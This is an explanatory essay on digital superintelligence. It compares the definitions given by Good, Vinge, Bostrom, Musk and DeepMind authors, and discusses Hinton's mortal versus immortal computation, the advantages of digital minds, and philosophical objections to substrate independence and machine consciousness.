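# Digital superintelligence compared with biological and collective superintelligence

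## What superintelligence means and where the phrase digital superintelligence comes from

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Nobody has built one. Writers have been imagining different routes to one for about sixty years: a computer program, a human brain with better genes or an implant, or many people and machines working together so well that the group outthinks any of its members.

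Digital superintelligence is superintelligence that runs on a digital computer, which holds and processes its working state as discrete symbols. A biological superintelligence would consist of living nerve tissue, and writers who discuss it usually mean an enhanced human. A collective superintelligence would be a system of many smaller minds that together far outperform any present cognitive system across many general fields. These categories overlap, since a million copies of one program working as a team would be both digital and collective.

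### From the ultraintelligent machine to superintelligence

The usual starting point is the British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 definition of an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes this definition and the argument Good based on it. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than people. It could design a better machine, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended.

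Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine by the date Good forecast, but people still use his argument that such a machine could design even better ones. A machine that designed computers better than any engineer would start the same loop, even if it wrote poor poetry. The word "all" in Good's definition describes the end state he pictured, in which a machine surpasses people in every field.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, widened the idea in a talk at a 1993 symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

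- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that wake up together with the people who use them;
- interfaces between person and computer so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the natural human intellect.

People remain part of the superhuman intelligence in every route except the first, though the word "superintelligence" now tends to suggest a data centre. Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under the name Intelligence Amplification, and expected these mixed routes to be easier because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. So far, however, programs have advanced much further than implants. Vinge noted that every route but the biological one depends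 on better computer hardware. He extrapolated the hardware trend and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. The rest of the literature has mostly used this definition. It drops the word "machine", and Bostrom deliberately left the implementation open, so a superintelligence could be a digital computer, an ensemble of networked computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue. He also left open whether it would be conscious. Specifying an "intellect" let him exclude companies and the scientific community.

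Bostrom's definition requires slightly less breadth than Good's ("practically every" instead of "all") and is more explicit about what breadth includes. A program that could prove every theorem put to it but could not calm an angry customer would not meet his definition. Bostrom did not say how much smarter "much smarter" is, and most of the later disagreement about thresholds is over that question.

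### Material, origin and kind of advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added a second set of distinctions, between three ways a mind can be superintelligent. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence gets its results from many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks far better, apart from any advantage in speed or numbers. Bostrom illustrates quality with the gap between humans and other animals, or between people who have a particular cognitive capacity and people who lack it. Vinge had already made part of this distinction. He called a human-equivalent mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for anything beyond that.

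*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, illustrates speed, collective and quality superintelligence with a baker who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Speed and quality describe how a system performs, whereas "collective" describes how it is put together, and *Superintelligence 5* suggests that joining minds may mainly be a way to become faster or better. Bostrom thought the three forms excel at different tasks, and so differ in "direct reach", but have the same "indirect reach" because any of them could eventually produce the others. For example, a well-organised crowd of ordinary researchers could, given enough time, design a mind that thinks faster or better than they do, though the claim about indirect reach doesn't specify how long that would take.

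None of the three forms is defined by what a mind is made of. The reading group's notes explicitly distinguish between whether a mind is an AI or an emulation and in what way it is better. An emulation, or whole brain emulation, is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Any description of a superintelligence therefore involves three separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

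| Imagined case | Material | How it came about | In what way it exceeds us |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI program that does science far better than any scientist | Digital chips | Engineers trained it | Quality |
| An emulated brain running a thousand times faster than the original | Digital chips | Engineers copied a living brain | Speed |
| A million copies of one AI working as a team | Digital chips | Engineers trained one and copied it | Collective |
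| A person with heavily edited genes | Neurons | Parents or doctors altered a human embryo | Quality |
| A mass of brain tissue grown in a laboratory | Neurons | Engineers built it from cells | Quality |
| A far better organised version of world science | Neurons, with computers in support | Institutions changed | Collective |

The emulated brain is made of the same material as the trained program but has human ancestry. The laboratory tissue is biological, like us, but designed by engineers. Vinge's user with the intimate computer interface would need two entries in the material column. Some combinations look very hard to fill. For example, nobody has a serious proposal for a speed superintelligence made of nerve cells. The definitions allow one, so if that cell of the grid is empty, the reason lies in how neurons work.

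The adjective "digital" describes only what a superintelligence is made of. Much of what people say about digital superintelligence is a further claim that digital hardware makes some kind of advantage, such as speed or numbers, easy to get. Such claims may well be true, but they need a separate argument, which may hold for one kind of advantage and fail for another.

### Where the phrase comes from

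Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, did more than anyone to make the phrase familiar. On August 3, 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was increasingly probable. A boot loader is a small program that loads the operating system when a computer starts and is then no longer needed. Arena's *The Silicon Man*, a magazine essay on the post, explains that humanity is the small program in this analogy, and its work is over once the larger one is running.

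In another August post, quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*, Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He may have taken the phrase "digital superintelligence" from the book, but neither post confirms it.

Musk chose "digital" over the more common "artificial" because he needed an opposite for "biological" in the other half of the sentence. He made the same contrast in later interviews. Axios, in *Elon Musk*, quoted him as calling artificial intelligence "just digital intelligence", which would come to exceed biological intelligence by a substantial margin. Engineers instead contrast "digital" with "analog", which refers to continuous rather than discrete signals. The difference doesn't matter as long as every serious candidate for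 a non-biological mind is a digital computer, but it starts to matter when somebody proposes a machine that computes with continuous physical quantities.

Musk kept using the phrase. In 2016 he told a conference run by the technology site Recode that if people created a "digital superintelligence that exceeds us in every way", it had better be benign (Leaf, 2017, *Elon Musk Fears A.I*). The phrase came up again in *Elon Musk*, a long Lex Fridman Podcast interview that also covered his brain-implant company, Neuralink. On April 2, 2025, he restated his original 2014 post without the hope it had expressed, writing that it increasingly appeared that "humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". Arena reads the change as surrender mixed with some awe. One sentence is little evidence for that reading, though the wording did shift from a fear to an observation.

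Two months later Musk spoke at a San Francisco event for about 2,000 computer science students and recent graduates, which Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, had announced in *Join us at AI Startup School*. According to Podex, a site that condenses talks, he used "digital superintelligence" to mean something smarter than any human at anything, and expected it that year or, "for sure", the next.

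*The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) used the phrase "digital superintelligence" in print two years before Musk's post. David Pearce is a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering by redesigning human biology, and his chapter is mostly about genetic enhancement. In it he imagines "narrow-spectrum" digital superintelligence on web-enabled chips, which people would build into their enhanced bodies and brains. He also asks whether anyone can build friendly "biological superintelligence", so both terms were in print by 2012. Pearce's web copy contains the same sentence about digital superintelligence, but he has revised that copy since (it discusses the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which the printed chapter does not), so the printed book is better evidence for the date. Pearce may not have been the first to use the phrase, since both words were common by then and anyone could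 have combined them.

Musk used "digital superintelligence" to mean what comes after humans, while Pearce used it to mean a component, a store of formal knowledge that an improved human would draw on. Pearce called it narrow because he held that a full superintelligence would need conscious experience and that digital computers have none. He also warned that the contrast between biological and artificial superintelligence, though convenient, may prove simplistic, because his enhanced humans would be full of chips. Without context, readers cannot tell from the phrase whether a writer expects humans to be replaced or enhanced.

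### Artificial, machine, digital

"Artificial superintelligence", often shortened to ASI, is a more common term than "digital superintelligence", but authors define it differently. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark defines artificial intelligence as non-biological intelligence. Pearce, in *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*, defines an artificial superintelligence as a "software-based system" that would be far better than every human at most or all kinds of intellectual work. In everyday English, "artificial" means only that somebody made the thing.

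The laboratory-grown brain tissue shows how much these terms differ. It is artificial in the everyday sense, because people made it. Tegmark's definition excludes it because it is biological, and Pearce's excludes it because it runs no software in the ordinary sense. A mind built from analog circuits would meet Tegmark's definition but would not be digital. "Machine superintelligence", which keeps Good's noun "machine", covers the analog circuits but not the tissue, unless one counts tissue as a machine. "Digital" is the narrowest of the three adjectives and the only one that refers to a way of storing and processing information.

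"Artificial superintelligence" and "digital superintelligence" refer to the same systems today, because the leading AI models all run on digital chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, still distinguishes the two words. It uses "artificial" when naming a level of ability and "digital" when listing what computers can do that brains cannot. Perfect copying, for example, depends on how a computer stores information, and an engineered mind that worked differently might not allow it. Meta's phrase "personal superintelligence" and Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" describe a purpose rather than a material.

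### How high the bar stands

People who agree on all of this can still mean very different things by "super". Roughly speaking, some standards now in use compare a system with individual people, others with all of humanity combined, and one with a large organised body of experts.

Good, Bostrom and Musk in his 2025 talk all compare the system with individuals. Good and Bostrom require a wide margin over the best people, while Musk's "smarter than any human at anything" requires no margin but allows no exceptions. A year earlier, Musk had forecast "AI that is smarter than any one human" by about the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). That wording is looser still, because it can be read as comparing the machine with one person at a time across the whole range of tasks, which gives a large advantage to a system that knows something about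 everything. Beating the best specialist in every field, such as the best chemist at chemistry and the best negotiator at negotiation, is much harder. Arena sets the most demanding standard, in which the digital mind outperforms what any human could possibly do at every known cognitive task, and suggests that it might be trillions of times "smarter" than all of humanity, a figure that has no meaning without a unit for smartness.

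People were already comparing AI with humanity as a whole around the time of Pearce's chapter. Salamon and Muehlhauser, in *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, wrote of systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". Musk used a similar bar in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he said that AI might exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years. But Salamon and Muehlhauser were describing what a system can do, while Musk was describing an amount. He asked how many petawatts of intelligence would be silicon and how many biological, and expected the human share to fall below one per cent. Because watts measure power rather than ability, enough mediocre machines would pass his bar even if they could not, alone or together, solve any problem beyond a good graduate student. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's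 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, advises readers to give Musk's timelines no weight, but the problem with using a sum would remain even if the timelines were accurate.

Genewein and colleagues give the most carefully specified definition. They take artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, it would have to outdo 200,000 person-years of skilled work within one year.

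The date in that scenario matters because human ability grows with human tools, so a standard based on human performance keeps rising. Experts with modern technology and enough time could build an ASI, have it solve the problem and claim the result as their own, so no machine could ever count as surpassing them. Experts starting in 2010 with ten years to work would not have enough time to do this. Another possible test would count a system as an ASI if adding a large group of people to it made virtually no difference to what it can do. It was set aside because it might set a much higher standard, and because it could wrongly suggest that people would have become pointless, when they would still be needed to get anything people find worthwhile from the system.

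All these lines are stipulations, and Genewein and colleagues are frank about it. They think of intelligence as a continuum and borrow a formal measure to support the picture. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are among the paper's authors, had earlier proposed scoring an agent on every task that a computer could in principle pose. In symbols, the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

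where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V(π, μ) is the reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is not computable, and Genewein and colleagues do not use it literally. It serves to show that the scale has a theoretical top, an ideal agent that Hutter named AIXI, and no natural notch below it at which "super" begins. They concede as much when they remark that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, and no higher, would arguably be a form of superintelligence too.

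They chose their high bar partly to avoid having to say where an individual ends and a group begins, and they allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances (running copies) acting in parallel. A digital superintelligence in their sense may therefore be collective by construction.

Measured against these bars, the AI of late 2026 is very uneven. AI systems have proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside push, can blow up in finite time. They have also produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Genewein and colleagues list both among recent results, along with the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Specialists had worked on the mathematical problems for years without solving them, so these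 results come close to the DeepMind bar, but only on a handful of problems, and the bar covers virtually all. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" to count even as AGI. On the loose reading of "smarter than any one human", one could argue that Musk's 2024 forecast came true roughly on time. Current AI does not meet the strict reading he gave the students in 2025, which included "at anything", and the second of his two years ends this month.

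## What makes a mind digital

A mind is digital if its working state consists of discrete symbols that someone can read out, store, and restore without loss on any machine that can run it. The working state is everything inside the mind that affects what it will do next, including what it has learned and its progress on its current task.

Discrete symbols make exact copying possible. A computer's memory cell holds an electric charge, which drifts, but the circuits treat every voltage in one range as a 1 and every voltage in another as a 0. A 1 that has drifted a little still counts as a 1, and copying it writes a new 1 at full strength, so small errors don't accumulate. A vinyl record has no such ranges, so each copy of a copy adds more noise.

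Having discrete parts is not enough to make a mind digital, because living things have them too. Neurons fire in all-or-nothing spikes, somewhat like 1s and 0s, but the strengths of their connections, the exact timing of the spikes and the concentrations of chemicals all vary continuously, and nobody can read all of them out of a living brain. DNA is closer to digital, because it uses four distinct letters and cells copy it very accurately, but it does not store what an animal has learned. Genewein and colleagues compare an AI's source code to DNA and its memory to a lifetime's experience, and point out that a computer can copy both the code and the memory perfectly.

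The last part of the definition, about restoring the state elsewhere, fits in one line:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), x(t)).

The complete state of a digital mind at step t, s(t), is a long but finite string of symbols. A fixed rule, f, takes s(t) and any input, x(t), and produces the next state. Any two machines that apply the same f to the same starting state and the same inputs will pass through exactly the same states, whatever they are made of and however long each step takes. An operator can pause such a mind by ceasing to apply f, speed it up by applying f more often per second, and back it up by keeping a copy of s.

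Real AI systems fall slightly short of this ideal. Large models run on chips that may add numbers in a different order between runs. Because computers round their results, two copies of a model sometimes give different answers to the same input even though their files are identical. Engineers can prevent this, but the model then runs more slowly.

### Immortal and mortal computation

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton introduced the best-known terms for this contrast in 2022. He called ordinary digital computation "immortal" because the same program or learned weights can run on another machine after the first one breaks. In "mortal" computation, the learned values are useful only on the device that learned them, so what it computes "dies with the hardware" (Hinton, quoted in Kleiner 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*).

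In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) proposes mortal computation as something engineers might choose. Digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing so that every machine of a given type behaves the same way. People originally wanted this uniformity because they had to tell computers exactly what to do, but a computer that learns what to do doesn't need it. Engineers could instead build cheap, low-power analogue hardware in which every component is slightly different, and let each device learn to exploit its own peculiarities.

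Mortal computers are hard to train. Today's AI models learn by backpropagation, which works out how a small change in each weight would change the final error. This requires an accurate mathematical description of every step between the weight and the output, and nobody has one for a device whose components all differ in unknown ways. Hinton says that a mortal computer would need a learning method that can use its analogue properties without a good model of them, and that no method yet found for analogue hardware scales as well as backpropagation. Passing on what a device has learned is also hard. A younger device has to learn by imitating the older one's outputs, while identical digital copies can pool the changes to their weights.

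Kleiner, a mathematician and philosopher, turned the contrast into a definition. A computation is immortal if it consists entirely of operations from some fixed reference set, combined in some order, and mortal otherwise. In practice the reference set is a processor's instruction set, the basic operations that the chip is guaranteed to carry out. Engineers can change a chip's size, speed and internal design as long as it still performs those operations, and programmers can use them to write whatever programs they like. In the definition of digital, an "adequate" machine can carry out the operations the program needs and has enough memory to hold the state.

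Kleiner also points out that Hinton's idea has two readings. On the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation whose details no outside programmer fully knows, because they depend on unmeasured quirks of the device. Someone with good enough measuring instruments could then turn a mortal mind into an immortal one. On the second reading, a mortal computation relies on physical properties that no symbol-following machine has, so even someone with those instruments could only approximate the mind.

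Calling digital models "immortal" somewhat overstates their durability. According to the abstract of a 2025 lecture on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, they survive the total destruction of their hardware "so long as the connection strengths are stored somewhere". Somebody has to keep the file and a machine that can run it, and a model is gone for good once its last copy is lost. A "mortal" device might still run for centuries, because Hinton's terms describe whether knowledge can leave the device that acquired it, not how long the device lasts.

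*Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that AGI may require mortal computation, even if engineers do not abandon immortal computation altogether. Developments since then have not supported this view, since the leading AI models, including those that produced the mathematical proofs of 2026, are all immortal in Hinton's sense. But these models do not yet count as AGI by the DeepMind standard, and mortal computation may still be needed for whatever they lack.

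### Five hard cases

Engineers call a chip "neuromorphic" if its design imitates nervous tissue, whether or not the chip is digital. The neuroscientist Anil Seth notes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that some neuromorphic chips send spikes between their components, while others compute with continuous quantities. A spiking chip is digital if it keeps its whole state in discrete memory, even if its wiring resembles a brain's. Analogue chips are not digital, and can be copied only approximately. An engineer could measure every value on an analogue chip to three decimal places and set up a second chip to match, which would be a good enough copy for many purposes. But the unmeasured decimals and the components would differ, so the second chip would drift away from the first.

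Seth describes an odder case from the 1990s. Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on natural selection to evolve circuits on reprogrammable chips, whose wiring depends on a stored string of bits. Some of the evolved circuits relied on the position of components relative to the chip's power supply. Others worked only at a particular room temperature, which Thompson tried to fix by evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures. Anybody could have copied the bits perfectly, but the copy might not have worked on another chip or in a warmer room. The digital parts together made a mortal computer, because some of what determined the circuit's behaviour was not in the bits. For a machine to count as digital, then, its digital memory has to hold everything that matters to what the machine does.

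Neurons grown on a chip are a biological system with a digital interface, and they fail to qualify as digital for a similar reason. A computer can store a full record of the digital signals the electrodes send and receive. But the tissue stores what it has learned in living connections that the electrodes do not capture, so nobody can recreate the culture by loading that record into a second dish.

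An emulated brain is digital despite its human origin, because its state is data and the rule that updates it is a program. Someone can therefore pause, store and copy it. Copies of the emulation are exact, but the emulation is not an exact copy of the living brain. Making it requires measuring continuous, messy tissue, which loses some detail, and every later copy lacks that detail too. An emulation meets the definition of digital whether or not the lost detail mattered.

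The last case is a person who relies on an AI assistant for most of their thinking. If the person dies, the assistant's weights and the record of their conversations survive, but the person's judgement about what to ask and which answers to trust does not. A superintelligence made this way would be only partly digital, and how much depends on how the two divide the work. One rough test is to remove the person and see how much worse the results get. Genewein and colleagues rejected a similar test as a definition of ASI, but it works better for classifying mixed systems. If performance hardly changes, the person is just using a digital mind, whereas a large drop means the person is still doing much of the thinking.

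### Which advantages come from being digital

There are three well-known lists of the advantages that digital minds would have over people. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) covers hardware, self-improvement and cooperation, as well as human handicaps that a digital mind might lack. Bostrom's 2014 book lists five hardware and five software advantages, which AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages. All three lists label the advantages "digital", but many of them have causes other than being digital.

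The table sorts the advantages by cause. An advantage comes from being digital if it follows from having a state that someone can store and restore exactly. It comes from being engineered if it depends on designers choosing how the mind works. Other advantages arise because a machine doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on the body's energy supply.

| Comes from | Advantage | Sotala | Bostrom, in AI Impacts | Genewein and colleagues |
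|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being digital | Exact copies | Copyability | Duplicability | Lossless replication |
| Being digital | Pausing, backup and restoring | Saved "snapshots" of a rested mind | Not listed | Lossless replication |
| Being digital | Moving to other hardware | Hardware upgrades | Not listed | Substrate independence |
| Being digital | Passing on what one copy learned | Transfer of skills | Memory sharing | Sharing of learning experiences |
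| Being digital and engineered | Shared goals | Perfect cooperation | Goal coordination | Not listed |
| Being engineered | Editing how the mind works | Improved algorithms, modifiable motivation | Editability | Not listed |
| Being engineered | New mental modules | New modules and senses | New modules, modalities and algorithms | Not listed |
| Being engineered | Fewer human biases | Human handicaps | Not listed | Not listed |
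| No skull | Size, with the power to match | Parallel power and memory | Number of elements, storage capacity | Parallel processing, working memory |
| No skull | More senses and wider channels | Superior communication | Extra sensors | Input and output speed |
| Being electronic | Faster parts and signals | Serial power | Speed of elements and of internal communication | Internal processing speed |

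Speed has its own row because none of the three causes explains it. Electronic parts switch much faster than neurons in both digital and analogue circuits. A warehouse full of analogue chips could also be far larger than a brain that has to fit in a skull, and so could a mass of laboratory-grown brain tissue, if somebody could keep it alive. A mortal superintelligence could therefore be fast, enormous and cleverly designed, but it could not be backed up or duplicated, and teaching its successors would be slow.

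The engineered advantages take up much of Sotala's list but are absent from the one by Genewein and colleagues, partly because Genewein and colleagues were looking for properties that grow with computing power, which the ability to redesign a mind does not obviously do. Sotala had already noted that most of these advantages depend on digital minds being easy to understand and modify, which he thought might be false, particularly for emulations. With today's AI models, for example, engineers can change any weight within seconds, but they seldom know which weights to change to get a particular improvement.

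Sotala also describes a way round this problem. A mind could make thousands of copies of itself, alter each one differently, test them all over a long period and delete those that did not improve. A person could not do this with their own brain, because they have only one. The method requires exact copying, plenty of hardware and a good test, but little understanding, so being digital can partly make up for a lack of engineering insight.

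Being digital also has disadvantages. Genewein and colleagues accept that analogue computation could in principle use less energy, and that a digital mind must convert between analogue and digital signals to deal with a continuous world. They also report a concern from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people have to build rich models of the world and of one another, and think in compact abstractions, because they take in and give out information much more slowly than they process it. A digital mind with fast input and output faces less pressure to do this and might never learn to. Models trained on human writing do seem to pick up many human abstractions, which weakens the objection, though Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is enough.

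### The argument for substrate independence

"Substrate independence" has two meanings, and people often use evidence for one to support the other. In the list by Genewein and colleagues, it means that an AI can move from one digital computer to another, perhaps even while running. That is true almost by definition. Philosophers use the term for the much bolder claim that the same mental process could run in neurons or in silicon. The bold claim supports a short argument:

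1. Intelligence depends on functional organisation, meaning the way a system's parts affect one another and turn inputs into actions. What the parts consist of does not matter in itself.
2. Digital computers can realise that organisation.
3. So a digital mind can be as intelligent as a brain, and its speed, size and number become things that engineers can adjust.

The premises don't fully support the conclusion. A computer might implement the right organisation but run at a thousandth of a brain's speed and use as much electricity as a city, in which case nobody could adjust much. The argument needs a further premise about speed and energy use, which philosophers seldom supply.

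"That organisation" in the second premise is also ambiguous. It could mean the organisation of the human brain, or any organisation that can produce intelligence. Uploading a brain requires the premise to be true in the first sense, but building a superintelligent program requires only the second, because the program doesn't have to work like a brain. Most objections to substrate independence target the first sense.

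Defenders of the first premise usually appeal to multiple realisability, the idea that the same kind of mental state can occur in physically different systems. The philosopher Hilary Putnam popularised the idea in the 1960s. Octopuses are a favourite but imperfect example. They see and solve problems with brains laid out very differently from ours, but those brains also consist of neurons. Seth quotes a stricter standard from the philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, which requires "relevantly the same function" performed "in relevantly different ways".

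Computers easily meet the second half of that standard. Whether they meet the first depends on how finely one describes the function. A person and a chess program both win games of chess, but they choose their moves differently, and Seth remarks that computers play "a version of" chess without a humanlike understanding of it. Definitions of superintelligence use the coarse description. They are based on whether a system outperforms people, so a machine's proof of a theorem counts even if its method is unlike a person's. If that is what intelligence means, the performance of current AI is already strong evidence for the first premise over a wide range of tasks.

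Seth prefers the term "substrate flexibility", because nobody should expect every material to be able to support a mind. This seems right, and it doesn't weaken the argument, which needs silicon to be suitable but not every other material.

The second premise has its own thought experiment, versions of which date from around 1980. The philosopher David Chalmers developed the best-known one in 1995. In it, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts. Because each part responds to every possible input exactly as the old neuron did, the person behaves exactly as before even once the whole brain is silicon. In this scenario, the silicon brain must be at least as intelligent as the original. Chalmers was more interested in whether it would be conscious, which takes a separate argument.

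### Objections about intelligence

The weak point of the replacement story is its assumption that the silicon part behaves "exactly as the old neuron did". Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, argues that it would inevitably behave differently, because metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine timing all influence what neurons do. Seth summarises a further point from the philosopher Rosa Cao: neurons use nitric oxide as a signal, and it diffuses freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Evolution also had no reason to keep a neuron's signalling separate from its self-maintenance. Seth adds that some neurons appear to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals.

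These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will ever carry out the replacement, but weaker reasons to doubt the second premise. A brain keeps working when cells die, when its temperature shifts by a degree and when its owner drinks coffee, so its abilities cannot depend on every molecular detail being exact. It is still unclear how much detail a model must include. In 1998 Bostrom thought it "a good bet" that simplified, standardised elements could replace neurons, and he judged that the balance of neurotransmitters carries very little information compared with the pattern of connections. Cao's examples make that bet look riskier. If she is right about how much detail matters, an emulation will need much more computing power than Bostrom hoped, though this problem does not affect programs that aren't meant to copy a brain.

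Seth describes a measurement that could help settle this disagreement. A higher-level description of a system is "informationally closed" if knowing the lower-level details would not improve predictions at the higher level. Computers are closed by design. If you know the bits and the program, knowing the exact voltages doesn't help you predict what the program will do next. Thompson's evolved circuits were not closed, because predicting their behavior also required knowing the temperature. Researchers have begun to develop measures of closure that could be applied to brains. If recordings showed that spikes and connection strengths predict later spikes about as well as any finer description, emulation would look much more promising. If closure failed at every level down to the chemistry, that would settle the argument about copying brains in favor of Cao's side, but not the argument about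 building other minds.

A more mathematical objection is that digital computers can only approximate continuous processes. Seth mentions chaotic systems, in which a tiny initial difference grows until two runs have nothing in common. A simulated brain would therefore soon diverge from the original. But the original would also diverge from its earlier course if one could rewind it and move a few molecules. An emulation loses nothing that matters to intelligence if its thoughts are ones the person might plausibly have had.

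Other critics argue that all real information processing uses energy, and that how a system gets and uses energy depends on its material, so information processing depends on its material and substrate independence is false. The conclusion does not follow if "depends" changes meaning between steps. A calculator's material affects how fast its battery runs down, but not its answer to seven times eight. Defenders of the energy argument concede that it is not strictly deductive, and claim only that substrate independence fails in important practical cases. This weaker claim is reasonable, since a network of artificial neurons built out of toilet paper could in principle compute anything a brain does, but would be useless in practice. Energy limits how far engineers can adjust the speed, size and number of digital minds, and the argument about those adjustments lacked a premise about this limit.

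*Is the mind a program?* argues that cleanly separating software from hardware takes a lot of energy, and that evolution does not produce such separations because it builds each new mechanism out of whatever already exists. Seth similarly argues that keeping 1s and 0s intact takes energy for constant error correction, so brains, which are very efficient, are probably not doing immortal computation. This is persuasive as a claim about brains, but it does not show that immortal computation cannot do what brains do, just as the efficiency of birds did not show that aeroplanes could not fly.

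A potentially more serious objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who suggested that neurons have to compete for energy and that this struggle may be essential to intelligence. If so, computer parts that get their electricity without competing for it would lack something important. The essay *Questioning computationalism* gives the obvious reply that programmers can simulate competition in software, as they have for decades with genetic algorithms, which breed better solutions from a population of candidates. The essay also records a later, more sympathetic view of Dennett's idea and leaves the question open. Still, competition is a form of organisation that a program can have, so the objection works only if intelligence requires competition for real energy.

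Seth makes a weaker claim about intelligence than about consciousness. He thinks some forms of intelligence might be distinctively biological, because they rely on patterns of organisation found only in living systems or on having a body in a particular environment. But intelligence is about doing things, so a sufficiently accurate simulation of an intelligent process may itself be intelligent. He still leaves room for abilities that no simulation on silicon could match, and cites the biologist Michael Levin, who makes a case for them. There is no agreed example of such an ability so far.

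### Objections about consciousness

A system could logically have the abilities of an intelligent being without any conscious experience. Several of the most famous arguments against thinking machines are about experience or understanding, so they do not show any limit on what a machine can do.

The best-known argument that running a program is not enough for understanding is John Searle's Chinese room. In 1980 the American philosopher imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. By following the rules, the person writes replies that a native speaker cannot distinguish from a fluent writer's, but understands none of them. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not sufficient for understanding. The standard reply is that the whole system of person, rulebook and notes might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Either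 way, Searle's argument assumes that a program could perform perfectly, so it is not a reason to expect that programs will perform badly.

A related objection is that simulating a thing does not produce it. Seth points out that nothing gets wet inside a computer that is forecasting rain. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add numbers. Both examples are correct, because rain requires water, whereas addition only requires getting from inputs to the right output. Intelligence, as most people in this debate define it, is like addition in this respect. Nobody knows whether consciousness is more like rain or addition, and each example mainly persuades people who have already decided.

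The neuron-replacement story has the same problem. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that the person's experience would fade during the operation while their behaviour stayed the same. The philosopher Ned Block answers that the story assumes what it is meant to show. If experience does depend on living tissue, then replacing the tissue will change it, however strange that seems. Seth adds that a person's experience can change without the person noticing.

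Kleiner offers a proof that consciousness cannot be a digital program even if it is a computation. The proof assumes that having some experience requires performing a certain computation, and that some animal has the experience but cannot be programmed, because it cannot carry out the basic operations of any processor's instruction set. Kleiner argues that anything that runs a program must be able to carry out the program's operations, so the animal's computation is not a program. Any computation that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a digital computer) can perform could be written as a program, so Kleiner concludes that the animal's computation must be of another kind, mortal computation.

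The step about basic operations is doubtful. A circuit wired only to add numbers cannot be programmed, but a laptop program can add the same numbers. If the two perform the same computation, the step is false. Kleiner could answer that they perform different computations because they reach the sum through different operations. But this is a very specific sense of "computation", and someone who thinks that experience is a kind of computation need not accept it. The proof also rules out the first of Kleiner's two readings of Hinton, on which a mortal computation is an ordinary one that nobody fully knows. The proof assumes that every ordinary computation can be written as a program and that every program is immortal, so no ordinary computation can be mortal. Kleiner is cautious about the result and allows that digital machines might turn out to realise mortal computations.

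Seth's case for biological naturalism, his view that only living systems can be conscious, is less formal and relies on an account of what brains are for. He thinks that perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals, and that brains evolved to make such guesses mainly to keep the body alive. Emotions are guesses about the body's own condition. Even single cells work to stay alive, by constantly rebuilding their own material. In this view, there is no level at which the living machinery stops and a separable program begins. A computer does not rebuild itself, and its program would run the same way if it did.

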